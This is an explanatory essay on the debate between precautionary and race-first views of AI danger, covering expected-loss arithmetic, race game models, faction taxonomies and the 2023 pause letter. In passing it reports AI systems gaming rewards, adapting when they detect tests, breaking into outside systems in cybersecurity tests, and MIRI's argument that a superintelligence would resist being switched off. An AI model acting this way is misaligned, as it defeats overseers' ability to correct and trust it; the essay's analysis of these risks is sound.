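# The precautionary and race-first camps in the debate over AI danger

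## The two positions and the estimates that divide them

Many people who agree that artificial intelligence (AI) could become powerful enough to do great harm disagree about where the harm would come from. The precautionary camp thinks the greater danger is building AI whose risks its makers do not understand or cannot control. The race-first camp worries more that a rival state or company will get the most powerful AI first. In American debates, the rival is nearly always China.

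A position is a claim about danger, and a camp is the people, organisations and funders that act on it. Supporting a camp's policies does not require holding its position. A company may support race-first policies because they suit its business, and a researcher who fears losing control of AI may also want to keep advanced chips out of Chinese hands. The disagreement reaches legislatures because the remedies conflict. People who fear the technology itself usually want tests, rules and perhaps delay, while those who fear the rival want speed. The latter often oppose a proposed rule with the race argument, which is that lawmakers should reject it because it would let China or another rival pull ahead.

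### Terms

Today's leading AI models are neural networks, which contain billions of adjustable numbers called parameters or weights. During training, software adjusts these numbers repeatedly until the network does well on its examples and tasks. Nobody programs the resulting behaviour by hand. Frontier AI companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, build the most capable models of the day. They mostly sell access to their models and keep the weights private. An open-weight model is one whose trained weights anyone may download and run, so its maker cannot take it back.

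Training AI models takes enormous numbers of specialised chips, and governments use export controls to limit foreign countries' or persons' access to chips, chipmaking equipment or models. Inside the United States, much of the argument is about federal preemption, in which a national law or order overrides or blocks state laws.

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that performs most cognitive tasks at least as well as the most competent humans. Superintelligence greatly exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. It might follow AGI quickly, because AI that can do AI research could help build a better successor, which could help build an even better one. Researchers call this loop an intelligence explosion.

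Alignment is the problem of getting an AI system to pursue the goals its makers intended. Rendall and colleagues describe two ways this goes wrong. Developers train systems with rewards that only stand in for what they want, and capable systems often find unintended ways to collect the reward. Training also reinforces behaviour regardless of the goal behind it, so many different goals could produce the same good behaviour in training but different behaviour afterwards. Precautionary writers most fear loss of control, in which AI systems act against human intentions and people cannot stop or correct them. Some of these writers want a ban. Others want pacing, which means limiting how fast AI capabilities improve, without stopping development, so that safety work can keep up.

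### Two advocates

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) state the precautionary position about as starkly as anyone has. The title of their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, states its thesis. In a sentence quoted in Lawfare's review, they write that if any group anywhere builds a superintelligence with methods and understanding at all like today's, "then everyone, everywhere on Earth, will die."

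MIRI's *The Problem* argues first that AI progress has no reason to stop at the human level. Transistors switch at least ten million times faster than neurons fire, and the Go program AlphaGo Zero surpassed every human player after three days of training without seeing a human game. The paper then argues that a superintelligence would behave as if it had goals, since finishing long and difficult tasks takes a disposition to work around obstacles. For almost any goal, being switched off or altered is an obstacle, and more power and resources are a help. Finally, it argues that the goals would be the wrong ones, because developers grow these systems and cannot inspect or set what they end up pursuing. MIRI compares this to evolution, which selected humans for passing on their genes but also gave them a taste for junk food. Engineers normally fix such mismatches by trial and error, but a superintelligence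 with the wrong goals may not allow a second trial. MIRI's research leaders put the chance of human extinction above 90 percent if governments do not act aggressively and soon.

Much of this argument concerns systems that nobody has built yet, so evidence from current ones can give it only limited support. Rendall and colleagues point to AI systems that knowingly break rules in pursuit of reward, and to others that can tell when they are being tested and sometimes adapt. Both findings fit the argument, but neither shows that a superintelligence would end up with lethal goals. Rendall and colleagues also quote the researcher Rose Hadshar, who concluded in 2023 that it was hard to be extremely confident either that such systems pose a large existential risk or that they pose none.

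Marc Andreessen, a co-founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, made the race-first case in *Why AI Will Save the World*, an essay published in June 2023 on the firm's website, a16z. Of the five common fears he discussed, he dismissed the idea that AI will kill people as a "category error", arguing that AI is mathematics and code that people own and control, and is no more likely to come alive than a toaster. He also dismissed worries about harmful output, mass unemployment and inequality. He accepted the fifth fear, that AI will help bad people do bad things, but thought existing criminal law and defensive uses of AI could deal with it. He then added a sixth: "The single greatest risk of AI is that China wins global AI dominance".

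His reason was that China's rulers see AI as a tool for controlling their population and mean to spread it abroad through telephone networks, development loans and consumer apps. He argued that the West should therefore push AI into its economy as fast and hard as it can. He compared this to how Ronald Reagan outcompeted the Soviet Union, and ended the essay with "We win, they lose" (Fortune, 2023).

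Andreessen's firm invests in AI companies, so he has a stake in the debate. He has accused the other side of having one too, writing that many AI safety researchers are paid to be "doomers". Neither side's motives show whether its argument is correct. Andreessen's better objection is that the precautionary claim is hard to test. He asked what observation would refute it and how anyone would know that a danger zone was near. The toaster comparison is weaker, because MIRI's argument does not require AI to be alive or have desires. The chess program Stockfish is not alive and has no desires, but it plays to win and changes its plans whenever an opponent blocks them.

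### What both take for granted

The two sides are hostile to each other, but both expect AI to be decisive. Andreessen expects it to become the control layer for everything in the world. MIRI expects it to surpass humans in economic, scientific and military matters. In Washington, this idea became "decisive strategic advantage", which Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* explains as the belief that whoever reaches AGI first will seize lasting dominance.

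Both camps also agree that somebody will build advanced AI if nobody intervenes. Andreessen infers that prohibition is futile, since the knowledge is already public and suppressing it would take a totalitarian world government. Yudkowsky and Soares infer that a ban must be worldwide, because a single builder anywhere is enough to cause catastrophe.

This leaves out people who doubt that AI will be so powerful, or powerful so soon. Rendall and colleagues cite sceptics who observe that even brilliant ideas must get through procurement and production before they change an economy. Some sceptics work for governments that often talk about racing. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, called the notion of imminent AGI "a distraction", according to Transformer. Officials who share his view define winning as getting the world to run on American chips and software. That is a contest for market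 share, with no point at which one side wins for good and leaves the other helpless. Whether the Chinese government is pursuing AGI at all is a separate question.

People concerned mainly with present harms, such as biased hiring software, misinformation, or the use of artists' work without permission, also fit poorly into either camp. The blogger Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, calls these concerns "AI ethics" and reserves "AI safety" for alignment and hostile superintelligence. Andreessen lumps the two together to reject both. Yudkowsky and Soares's case for a ban does not depend on present harms.

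### An expected-loss calculation

With so much shared, the remaining dispute comes down to a handful of estimates. A small calculation helps to show which ones. Expected loss is the average loss over all possible outcomes, with each outcome weighted by its probability. For a country or company that is deciding how fast to go, a bare version is:

expected loss = (1 − q) × p × C + q × R

Here q is the chance that the rival is first, and p is the chance that one's own side causes a catastrophe with its AI if it is first. C is the loss from that catastrophe, and R is the loss if the rival is first. Being first without a catastrophe counts as no loss.

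The following numbers are invented. C is 100. When both sides go at full speed, the chance of catastrophe, p, is 0.2, and the rival's chance of being first, q, is 0.1. If one side slows down alone, p falls to 0.1 but q rises to 0.3. If both slow down, p falls to 0.1 and q stays at 0.1.

| Choice | p | q | Loss if R = 60 | Loss if R = 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race at full speed | 0.2 | 0.1 | 24 | 22 |
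| Slow down alone | 0.1 | 0.3 | 25 | 19 |
| Both sides slow | 0.1 | 0.1 | 15 | 13 |

With R at 60, racing is slightly better: its expected loss is 0.9 × 0.2 × 100 + 0.1 × 60 = 24, compared with 0.7 × 0.1 × 100 + 0.3 × 60 = 25 for slowing alone. With R at 40, slowing alone is better, at 19 compared with 22. The two options are equal at R = 55. Two people could therefore agree on every probability in the table and still want opposite policies, if they disagree about whether a rival's victory is more than 55% as bad as a catastrophe.

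Andreessen's position amounts to setting p at about zero. That leaves only q × R, so with R at 60 the expected loss is 6 for racing and 18 for slowing, and any rule that helps the rival adds to the loss with no offsetting benefit. Yudkowsky and Soares set p close to 1. They also hold, in *Why not use international cooperation to build AI safely*, an online supplement to their book, that "it doesn't matter who's in charge", which makes R equal to C. The expected loss is then about 100 however fast anyone goes. They want nobody to build superintelligence for a long time, though they do want it eventually. The formula has no term for that outcome because it assumes somebody always builds it first.

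Most people are somewhere between, and for them each estimate matters.

Expert opinion on p covers nearly the whole range. In *But experts don't all agree about the risks!*, Yudkowsky and Soares cite Geoffrey Hinton, who shared a Turing Award for the research behind modern AI and puts the odds of AI killing everyone above one half. Yann LeCun, who shared the same award, dismisses the danger. Yudkowsky and Soares read the split as a sign of an immature science, which is fair, but immaturity isn't evidence for any particular number. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) settle on a 15 percent chance of catastrophe from racing to superintelligence. They base it on careful surveys of opinion about an unprecedented event, in which between 38 and 51 percent of researchers saw at least a 10 percent chance of a disaster on that scale.

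The choice also depends on how much slowing down would reduce the risk. If it lowered p only from 0.2 to 0.18, slowing alone would have an expected loss of 24.6 even with R at 40, and racing would be the better choice. People outside the race-first camp might also doubt the benefit. MIRI thinks the field is nowhere near a solution to alignment, and if so, a modest delay may achieve little.

Alexander disputes the estimate of how much slowing would raise q. Late in 2025 he estimated that the safety laws then under discussion, which mostly required companies to test their models and disclose their safety policies, would add about 1 percent to the cost of training a model, and the next round of demands perhaps another 1 percent. By his arithmetic, the two rounds together would reduce the United States' roughly tenfold advantage over China in computing power to about 9.8 times. If slowing raised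 q only from 0.1 to 0.12 in the example, the expected loss would be 16 from slowing and 24 from racing, even with R at 60. This is a strong argument against assuming that every safety rule gives China a meaningful advantage. It does not apply to a unilateral pause, and it depends on a lead in chips that smuggling and looser export rules could eliminate, as Alexander himself complains.

R is the least clear of the four because it combines the chance that the rival's AI also causes a catastrophe with the harm of living under the rival's dominance if it does not. If the rival runs the same risk of 0.2, an R of 60 implies that its victory without a catastrophe would do a harm of 50, half that of the catastrophe. Whether that is too high depends on how complete the victory would be. Rendall and colleagues cite the political scientist James Fearon, who argues that countermeasures could protect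 a nuclear deterrent even from a superintelligence, and others who expect espionage to make any lead short-lived. R would be lower if they are right.

The four estimates also cannot be chosen independently. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that the assumptions that make a race attractive also make it extremely dangerous. Anyone who thinks superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage should expect a rival that cares about its survival to fear that advantage, and perhaps to start a war to prevent it. The formula leaves out war between great powers. Including it would make racing look worse, but nobody knows by how much, and Rendall and colleagues themselves doubt that the United States or China would readily attack a nuclear-armed rival over its data centres.

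### Whether agreement is possible

The bottom row of the table shows why both camps spend so much time on treaties. If both sides slow, the loss with R at 60 is 15, well below the 24 from racing and the 25 from slowing alone. A race-first advocate can accept these figures and still favour racing because they believe the other side will never slow down, or will cheat.

In the example, neither side would gain by cheating. A side that raced while its rival slowed might push q as low as zero, but p would go back up to 0.2 and the loss would be at least 20. Each side does best to slow if it expects the other to slow, and to race if it expects the other to race, so the obstacle to slowing is a lack of trust.

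A smaller danger makes agreement harder. Let p be 0.05 at full speed and 0.025 after slowing, with the rest unchanged. If both sides slow, each loses 8.25, which is still better than the 10.5 each loses if both race. But if racing against a slowed rival cuts q to 0.02, the side that races loses only 6.1. Each side then gains by defecting whatever the other does, but both end up worse off than if they had kept the agreement, which is a prisoner's dilemma. Yudkowsky and Soares concede something close to this in *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, where they allow that a reckless state might gamble on a 95 percent chance of great wealth and power against a 5 percent chance of killing everyone. They reply that the real odds are nothing like that, and that leaders who understood them would sign a treaty and help to enforce it, by military force if necessary.

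Roussel and colleagues analyse the same problem with two states that can each pause or race. They vary the gap in capability between the states, the size of the winner's advantage, the harm an uncontrolled superintelligence would do and the uncertainty about whether anyone can build one. If the harm is great enough, both states pause out of self-interest, without a treaty. If it is small compared with the winner's advantage, both race, especially when they are nearly level. Between these extremes, the outcome in some cases depends on trust, while in others the leader pauses and the laggard keeps racing because it sees a chance to overtake. Uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible widens the range of conditions in which pausing makes sense. Two of the paper's seven authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition on superintelligence,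 but the analysis also identifies conditions that favour racing. They write that the room for a moratorium appears limited at present, but they think it is growing because governments and the public are taking the danger more seriously.

### The model of Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman

The expected-loss example takes p and q as given. In a real race, each side chooses its level of caution partly in response to the others, and the probabilities depend on those choices. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents an early and influential model of this.

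In the model, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a random capability c between 0 and a maximum µ, and each picks a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). A team's score is c − s, so caution slows it down, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI then works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is "enmity" and serves much the same purpose as R. At e = 0 a team values a rival's success as much as its own, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. When µ is large, capability decides the race and a team gains little by reducing safety. Armstrong and colleagues look for the Nash equilibrium, the set of choices in which no team can gain by changing only its own choice.

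When no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, all choose the same safety level s, and each wins with probability 1/n. If one team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning in place of a rival is worth s × e, so the team gains ε × s × e/µ. It also loses ε/n from the extra risk in cases where it would have won anyway. The gain and loss are equal at s = µ/(en), so teams choose that level, or total safety if µ is at least en. The chance of disaster is therefore 1 − µ/(en) in the first case and zero in the second.

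When more teams compete, each one trims its safety precautions further. Each is less likely to win, so it suffers the consequences of its own recklessness less often, while the gain from trimming stays the same.

Knowledge works differently. If each team knows only its own capability, strong teams stay careful and weak ones gamble. If all capabilities are public, the strongest team always wins, and it picks a safety level just low enough that the runner-up would gain nothing by undercutting it. That level is its lead divided by e. A comfortable lead permits full safety, whereas a leader with a rival at its heels takes almost no precautions. A team in the dark has to choose one moderate level for every circumstance. A team that can see the field can cut deeply whenever the race is close. Setting µ to 2 in the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues gives these chances of disaster:

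| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 teams, e = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 5 teams, e = 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |

There are exceptions. Extra teams lower the risk when teams know only their own capability and skill matters a great deal, because only weak teams gamble and a weak team rarely wins against many competitors. Public knowledge can be safer than private knowledge when enmity and µ are both low, though total ignorance is always at least as safe as either.

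Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that their model gives all teams the same enmity toward each other, makes information either perfect or absent, and treats the whole race as a single step. They suggest reducing enmity through trust, shared technology or joint projects, but teams in the model cannot make deals. Nor can they decline to build, an option a precautionary reader will want. A race-first reader may object that enmity is capped at 1, which excludes any team that would prefer a disaster to a rival's victory.

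The 2013 model's assumption of a single step matters a good deal. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, let two firms adjust their speed continuously while safety research advances at a fixed rate. Whenever the leading firm's capability runs ahead of safety, both firms face a risk of disaster that would end their profits for good. Racing is the only equilibrium when that risk is low, and pacing is the only one when it is high. In between, either can happen, depending on what each firm expects of the other. They also find that hidden progress makes pacing harder to sustain, because a firm that develops in secret can build up a larger lead before its rival responds. In the 2013 model, where knowledge arrives just before one irrevocable choice, information about rivals mostly adds to the danger, but in a race that goes on for years it also lets each side check that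 the other is still holding back. Fudenberg and Koh had profit-seeking firms in mind, but think their results might also apply to competition between the United States and China.

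## How observers have divided the debate

Observers have also divided the debate by the danger people fear, by how fast they want AI to develop, and by whose interests they serve. Each method groups different people together. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, is hard to place under most of them because he warns that AI could kill people on an enormous scale and also runs one of the companies at the front of the race to build it.

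Vox's *The AI industry's civil war* (2026) summarises an essay in which Amodei describes three ways AI could cause a catastrophe. AI systems could turn against people, they could help a lone killer engineer a virus, or authoritarian states could use them to dominate their own populations permanently and perhaps conquer others. The fear of AI turning against people is precautionary, while the fear of dictatorships with powerful AI is close to the race-first position. Amodei's policies are also mixed. He wants transparency rules and safety tests, but *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei escalates war of words with Jensen Huang* (Lichtenberg, 2025) reports that Anthropic also supports export controls that "help secure America's lead". In February 2026 the company dropped a pledge to stop training more powerful models if their capabilities exceeded its ability to understand and control them. It argued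 that only a company with the most powerful systems can find and counter their dangers.

### The factions of 2023

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking AI companies to stop training their most powerful systems for six months, and journalists began explaining who was arguing with whom. Semafor's *The AI factions of Silicon Valley* (2023) mostly listed fears: killer robots, job loss, bias, privacy and national security. The only person it assigned to a fear was Yudkowsky, under killer robots. China appeared under privacy, for its surveillance of Uyghurs in Xinjiang, and under national security, as America's competitor. But the national security heading also covered critics of autonomous weapons, so a general who wants such weapons before China has them would share a category with a campaigner who wants to ban them. Amodei's fears fall under at least three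 of the five headings, so the list cannot place him, or anyone else with several of these fears, in a single group.

Louise Matsakis, one of Semafor's two reporters, thought the funding mattered more. She traced the most extreme warnings largely to effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence and reason to do the most good, and to the rich technologists who pay for its work on AI.

A Washington Post guide from April 2023, which ITPro Today reprinted as *Doomsday to Utopia* (2023), looked at both belief and money. It described four factions:

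- AI safety researchers work on alignment.
- AGI believers, such as the leaders of OpenAI and DeepMind, are excited about building it.
- Doomers, led by Yudkowsky, have concluded that a sufficiently powerful AI will wipe out humanity.
- Ethicists, such as the former Google researcher Timnit Gebru, warn about biased output and synthetic media, and many of them think the apocalyptic talk helps companies sell their products.

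Funding is a poor way to tell the first three groups apart. Open Philanthropy, a foundation with ties to effective altruism, funded safety research and gave Yudkowsky's MIRI about $14.8 million. The investor Peter Thiel gave MIRI $1.6 million, and Yudkowsky introduced him to DeepMind. Elon Musk invested in DeepMind, brought the idea of AGI to OpenAI's other founders, and later signed the letter asking for a pause. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, suggested that Yudkowsky might one day deserve a Nobel Peace Prize for accelerating AGI. The ethicists were largely outside this circle.

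The guide mentions Anthropic as a place where safety researchers work, but the company also builds the kind of system that AGI believers want. The guide does acknowledge that its groups are fluid. A larger omission is that none of the four groups fears a rival country. This may be because Andreessen's essay on China came out two months later, although Semafor had already listed competition with China as a concern.

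Later in 2023 the security technologist Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders treated people with that concern as a separate faction. *The A.I. Wars Have Three Factions, and They All Crave Power*, on the blog Schneier on Security, sorts people by the danger they talk about, the vocabulary they use and the interests they serve. "Doomsayers", including Geoffrey Hinton and his fellow AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio, talk about safety and extinction. "Reformers", including Gebru and Joy Buolamwini of the Algorithmic Justice League, talk about ethics and present harms. "Warriors" talk about security, citing either terrorists with dangerous technology or an arms race with China. Schneier and Sanders openly side with the reformers.

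The people Schneier and Sanders call warriors want opposite things. They count Altman and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg as warriors because the two asked for rules against criminals and terrorists. Schneier and Sanders think those rules would burden start-ups and protect the largest companies. They include Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of the start-up Inflection AI, because he wanted technology to accelerate. All three have a financial stake, and Schneier and Sanders make the same point about Google's former chief executive Eric Schmidt, who warned lawmakers about China while investing in national security. Knowing who has a stake may help to predict who will lobby for what, but, as with Andreessen's investments, it does not show who is right.

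Schneier and Sanders also give reasons to doubt both fears. They cite the roboticist Rodney Brooks against the doomsayers, because he expects the dangers to arrive slowly enough for people to change course. MIRI disagrees, saying that a superintelligence may not allow a second trial. Schneier and Sanders also argue that the warriors are wrong to expect any country to win a monopoly, since AI research is international. Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026) supports this argument by reporting that the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K3 reached frontier-level performance in July 2026, though a lead of a few months could still matter to anyone who expects a decisive advantage.

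Amodei's fears would make him a doomsayer in Schneier and Sanders's scheme, but his vocabulary and business would also make him a warrior. Optimists who mainly expect AI to make people richer are harder to place, because Schneier and Sanders mention people who describe AI in terms of economics but don't assign them to a faction.

### Ethics and alignment

In his 2026 essay *The overlooked divide in the AI debate*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström divides only the critics of AI. Some think it is dangerous because it is not intelligent enough. They worry about biased decisions on loans and jobs, or about chatbots that make things up, and they often dismiss language models as "stochastic parrots". Others, including Häggström, think AI is dangerous because it is becoming too intelligent. He wants governments to stop the race to superintelligence as soon as possible.

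Häggström used to hope for an alliance, since both groups distrust AI companies and want far-reaching regulation, but he now doubts that one is realistic. He argues that a halt would take public pressure and that people who keep insisting AI is stupid weaken that pressure. His example is Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic withheld from general release in April 2026 because it was so good at hacking. Critics still played down the model's competence, even though that competence was what made it dangerous.

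He also rejects the argument that AI must stay limited because it consists of simple mathematical operations. The human brain consists of simple parts too. Andreessen uses the same premise to argue instead that AI will not turn on people. According to Fortune (2024), Amodei gave him a similar reply: "The whole universe is math."

Amodei and most race-first advocates are among those who think AI is becoming too strong. Race-first advocates fear Chinese AI because they expect it to be powerful. Häggström's question therefore separates both camps from people concerned with present harms, but not from each other.

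Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024), in *Views on AI aren't binary*, object to a similar division between two stereotypes, which they call Ethics and Alignment. In the caricature, Ethics cares about inequality and bias, blames society and considers AI overhyped, while Alignment cares about extinction, treats it as a technical problem and believes the hype. Bristow and colleagues accept that the two groups do differ. Perhaps their deepest disagreement is over whether anyone will be able to build autonomous systems that nobody can control. People in Alignment generally think someone eventually will, while people in Ethics consider this negligibly likely in the foreseeable future. In weighing harms, Alignment also tends to focus on the greatest number of people, including future generations, while Ethics gives priority to those who are already disadvantaged.

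But people also disagree about other questions, such as whether AI will soon do most economically useful work, whether the power of AI companies is undemocratic, and whether open models are a serious risk. Their answers may correlate with the two stereotypes, though many people hold combinations of views that fit neither. Open-source developers, security professionals and accelerationists are other groups with their own views. On both the political left and right, some people take uncontrollable AI seriously and others do not.

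Bristow and colleagues also think the two-camp picture does harm. When people sort themselves into exclusive groups, conflict is more likely to escalate, and there are fewer "surprising validators", who make the other side easier to understand by publicly agreeing with it. If enough people believe the stereotypes, they may start to fit them.

Much of this also applies to the precautionary and race-first camps. Bristow and colleagues list the existence and implications of a global AI race among the many questions that divide people, and people's views on losing control of AI do not determine their views on China. Amodei, for example, worries about both. He is also something like a surprising validator, but this has not made him popular with either side. Lichtenberg reports that Nvidia accused him of "regulatory capture", and Vox reports that Yudkowsky thinks Anthropic will probably get everyone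 killed.

The argument from common ground applies less well to the precautionary and race-first camps. The Ethics and Alignment camps both want to regulate AI companies, so they can support the same bill for different reasons. A precautionary advocate and a race-first advocate will usually want opposite votes on a bill that delays the release of new models. They may agree on export controls, but when a legislature has to pass or reject a safety law, people have to choose one of two sides, however varied their opinions are. Bristow and colleagues also argue from examples, but showing how common mixed positions are requires surveys.

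### Dividing lines that involve the race

A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Are you here to win or the win the race?*, divides the AI safety community into two groups. It places the Future of Life Institute in the first, which wants regulation and slower development and is cautiously hopeful about international cooperation. The second group wants the United States to stay ahead of China, partly because a lead would leave more time for safety work. The post tentatively suggests that Open Philanthropy and the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy belong to this group. Max Tegmark, who heads the Future of Life Institute, has since made a similar distinction between a Camp A and a Camp B.

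This division describes Amodei better than the earlier ones because it allows for someone who fears AI and still wants to win. The post expresses distrust of such people because winning could become the goal and push safety aside. Anthropic's abandoned pledge gives that worry some support. However, the division covers only the safety community, so it leaves out people who want to beat China but were never much worried about AI.

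Vox instead places companies on a line between "accelerationists", who want to expand AI's capabilities as quickly as possible, and "doomers", who think extinction is almost certain unless governments or companies radically constrain AI. OpenAI, Meta and Google lean towards the accelerationist end, and Anthropic is further from it. The line shows how fast people want to go, but not why. Anthropic justified loosening its safety rules by pointing to competitors and the lack of regulation, so it might belong elsewhere on the line if its rivals slowed down.

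In August 2026, Axios divided the debate by whether people see the danger in concentrating AI or in spreading it. Zuckerberg and Nvidia's chief executive Jensen Huang fear that a few gatekeepers will control the technology. Amodei and the supporters of pacing fear that dangerous capabilities will spread faster than anyone can contain them. Amodei is no longer hard to place, because safety tests and chip controls are both ways of containing AI. Altman is hard to place, because OpenAI sells closed models but supports investment in open ones, and he wants the government to have the tools to slow development. The division also does not show who is race-first, since Huang argues that open models help America lead, while Amodei wants to stop China from catching up by restricting its access to chips and American models.

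Milton Mueller, a scholar of internet governance, classifies narratives rather than people. In an August 2026 essay for the Internet Governance Project, he describes two narratives that have driven AI policy for four years. In one, AI may escape human control, so the world should slow down and act collectively. In the other, the United States is in a race with China, so it should accelerate, protect its own industry and hold China back. Mueller's main claim is that many of the big players "want to believe both at the same time", although the policies conflict.

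Mueller finds the contradiction in the Trump administration, which in June 2026 disclaimed any licensing of AI models and then restricted foreigners' access to two of them. He also finds it in Anthropic, which he says signed an open letter that July asking the US government to support an international effort on tools for pacing AI development. Mueller thinks that effort would need China's cooperation, yet Anthropic wants to deny China advanced chips and accuses Chinese companies of "distilling" American models, meaning training their own models on the outputs. He calls this about as incoherent as policy can get. His claim that Anthropic signed the letter slightly overstates the evidence, since the signatories were individual employees of AI companies.

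Someone can consistently hold both fears, which in the expected-loss calculation means thinking that p and R are both high. Such a person may support export controls in case a joint slowdown fails, since a bigger lead makes it less risky to slow down alone. Mueller has a stronger argument about the remedies, because a government that cuts off China's chips and accuses its companies of theft will find it harder to build the trust that a joint slowdown needs. Amodei's position depends on whether a lead would give the United States the leverage to get an agreement or only give China another reason to refuse.

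Mueller prefers a third narrative, in which AI is one part of a global digital economy and develops under ordinary market constraints. People who hold this view look at where businesses use AI successfully, what AI companies spend and earn, and whether forecasts such as massive job losses come true. They see American and Chinese technology as interconnected, with users choosing from both, and expect competition and trade to benefit most societies.

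Mueller calls this account less ideological, but it also depends on an estimate. By dropping both camps' assumption that AI will be decisive, it treats both p and R as low. Sales and adoption figures are good evidence about jobs and growth but weak evidence about loss of control. Shortly before Mueller's essay, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their models had broken into outside systems during cybersecurity tests, as Axios reported. Those incidents were far from catastrophic, but they are hard to describe as ordinary market developments.

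### The labels

Some of the labels began as jokes. In an early 2023 conversation with Andreessen, transcribed by diyhpl.us as *twitter spaces bayeslord v. pmarca* (2023), the founders of effective accelerationism recall how a few people met in late-night online discussions to mock effective altruism. One of them, known as Zesty, came up with the parody name, usually shortened to e/acc. *Tech Strikes Back*, published in The New Atlantis, reports that a founder known as Beff Jezos announced the movement on Twitter in May 2022. "Accelerationism" was already the name of a strand of philosophy that sought to transform society by intensifying capitalism.

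The people described by this label often accept it. Fortune (2023) identifies Jezos as the former Google engineer Guillaume Verdon and reports that Andreessen and Garry Tan, head of the start-up programme Y Combinator, added e/acc to their online profiles. Andreessen had called himself an "un-ironic accelerationist" in the 2023 conversation, though he was not sure he was a full member.

An accelerationist need not be race-first. In *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, Beff Jezos derives the movement's aims from thermodynamics and evolution. He argues that the universe favours intelligence that captures more energy, and that free markets find it faster than governments can. He mentions China only as an example of surveillance that would still fail to control a complex society. He also professes no particular allegiance to biological life, which fits poorly with a main concern that one country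 should win. Andreessen's reason for speed in early 2023 was fifty years of economic and technological stagnation, and he made China the central danger a few months later.

"Decel", short for decelerationist, comes from the same circle. It began as an insult, and people tend to use it for others rather than themselves. In the 2023 conversation, Jezos claimed that decels want to slow technology down to keep control of it. By December 2023, Fortune was defining them as people whom accelerationists consider obstacles to progress, especially those who want to slow AI for humanity's safety.

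By 2008, people on internet forums were using "doomer" for those who expected oil to run out and society to collapse. Jezos later applied it to talented friends who had become depressed after reading Yudkowsky. The Washington Post guide used it more narrowly for people who expect AI to kill everyone, and distinguished them from safety researchers in general. That distinction soon disappeared. OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023. Although the board's reasons were still unclear, Fortune (2023) reported that Andreessen saw the affair as accelerationists against doomers, and *The Sam Altman drama points to a deeper split* (2023) described a fight between "doomers and boomers".

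In a 2025 interview that Lichtenberg describes, Amodei said he gets "very angry" when people call him a doomer. His father died in 2006 of an illness whose cure rate rose from 50 to roughly 95 percent within the next few years, and he says this taught him how much harm delay can do. Big Technology's *The Making of Dario Amodei* adds that he thinks critics mistake his support for export controls and safeguards for a wish to slow AI down. That is an objection to being called a decel rather than a doomer. But he also dismisses the claim that nobody can build AI safely as "nonsense", so he is not a doomer in the Post's sense either. The word is still used in politics, though. Stratechery's 2026 *An Interview with Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang About Accelerated Computing* covers Huang's frustration with doomers and their influence in Washington.

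The term "China hawk" comes from American foreign policy and is not specific to AI. Around 2000, a loose group of congressional staff, think-tank fellows, journalists and lobbyists for Taiwan argued that a rising China threatened vital American interests. They called themselves the "Blue Team", Inter Press Service reported. They called people who wanted closer relations with Beijing "panda-huggers", according to a Washington Post article quoted in Word Spy's entry for *panda hugger*.

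Observers of China policy have had the same trouble as observers of AI in dividing a debate into two camps. According to a Brookings analysis, people reduced the experts of the George W. Bush years to "dragon slayers" and "panda huggers" and missed a wide range of views inside the government. By 2019, The Asan Forum's *The Debate over US Policy toward China Heats Up* described doves, hawks, superhawks and a separate think-tank consensus close to the hawks.

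A hawk and a race-first advocate can want different AI policies. Amodei, whose critics call him a doomer, is more hawkish on chips than Nvidia because he wants tighter controls on what China can buy. Nvidia, which makes those chips, attacked his support for regulation in 2025, saying it was not "the way for America to win".

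## The public statements of 2023 and 2025

Three short public statements show more concretely where people stand, because people had to decide whether to sign them. The Future of Life Institute published the first in March 2023 and the third in October 2025. The Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy non-profit, published the second in May 2023. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed only the second, which was the only one that did not ask anyone to stop doing anything.

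### The pause letter of March 2023

The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) asked all AI companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. The pause was to be public and verifiable and to include every key developer. If companies did not agree to it quickly, the signatories wanted governments to impose a moratorium. During the pause, developers and independent experts would write shared safety protocols, and outside auditors would check that companies followed them. The signatories also called for new regulators, tracking of large pools of computing power, liability for harm caused by AI and public money for safety research.

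OpenAI had written that it might at some point be important to get independent review before training future systems, and to limit how fast the computing power used to create them grew. The signatories replied, "We agree. That point is now." The Institute stressed in *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) that it was not asking for a halt to all AI research or to the use of products already on the market.

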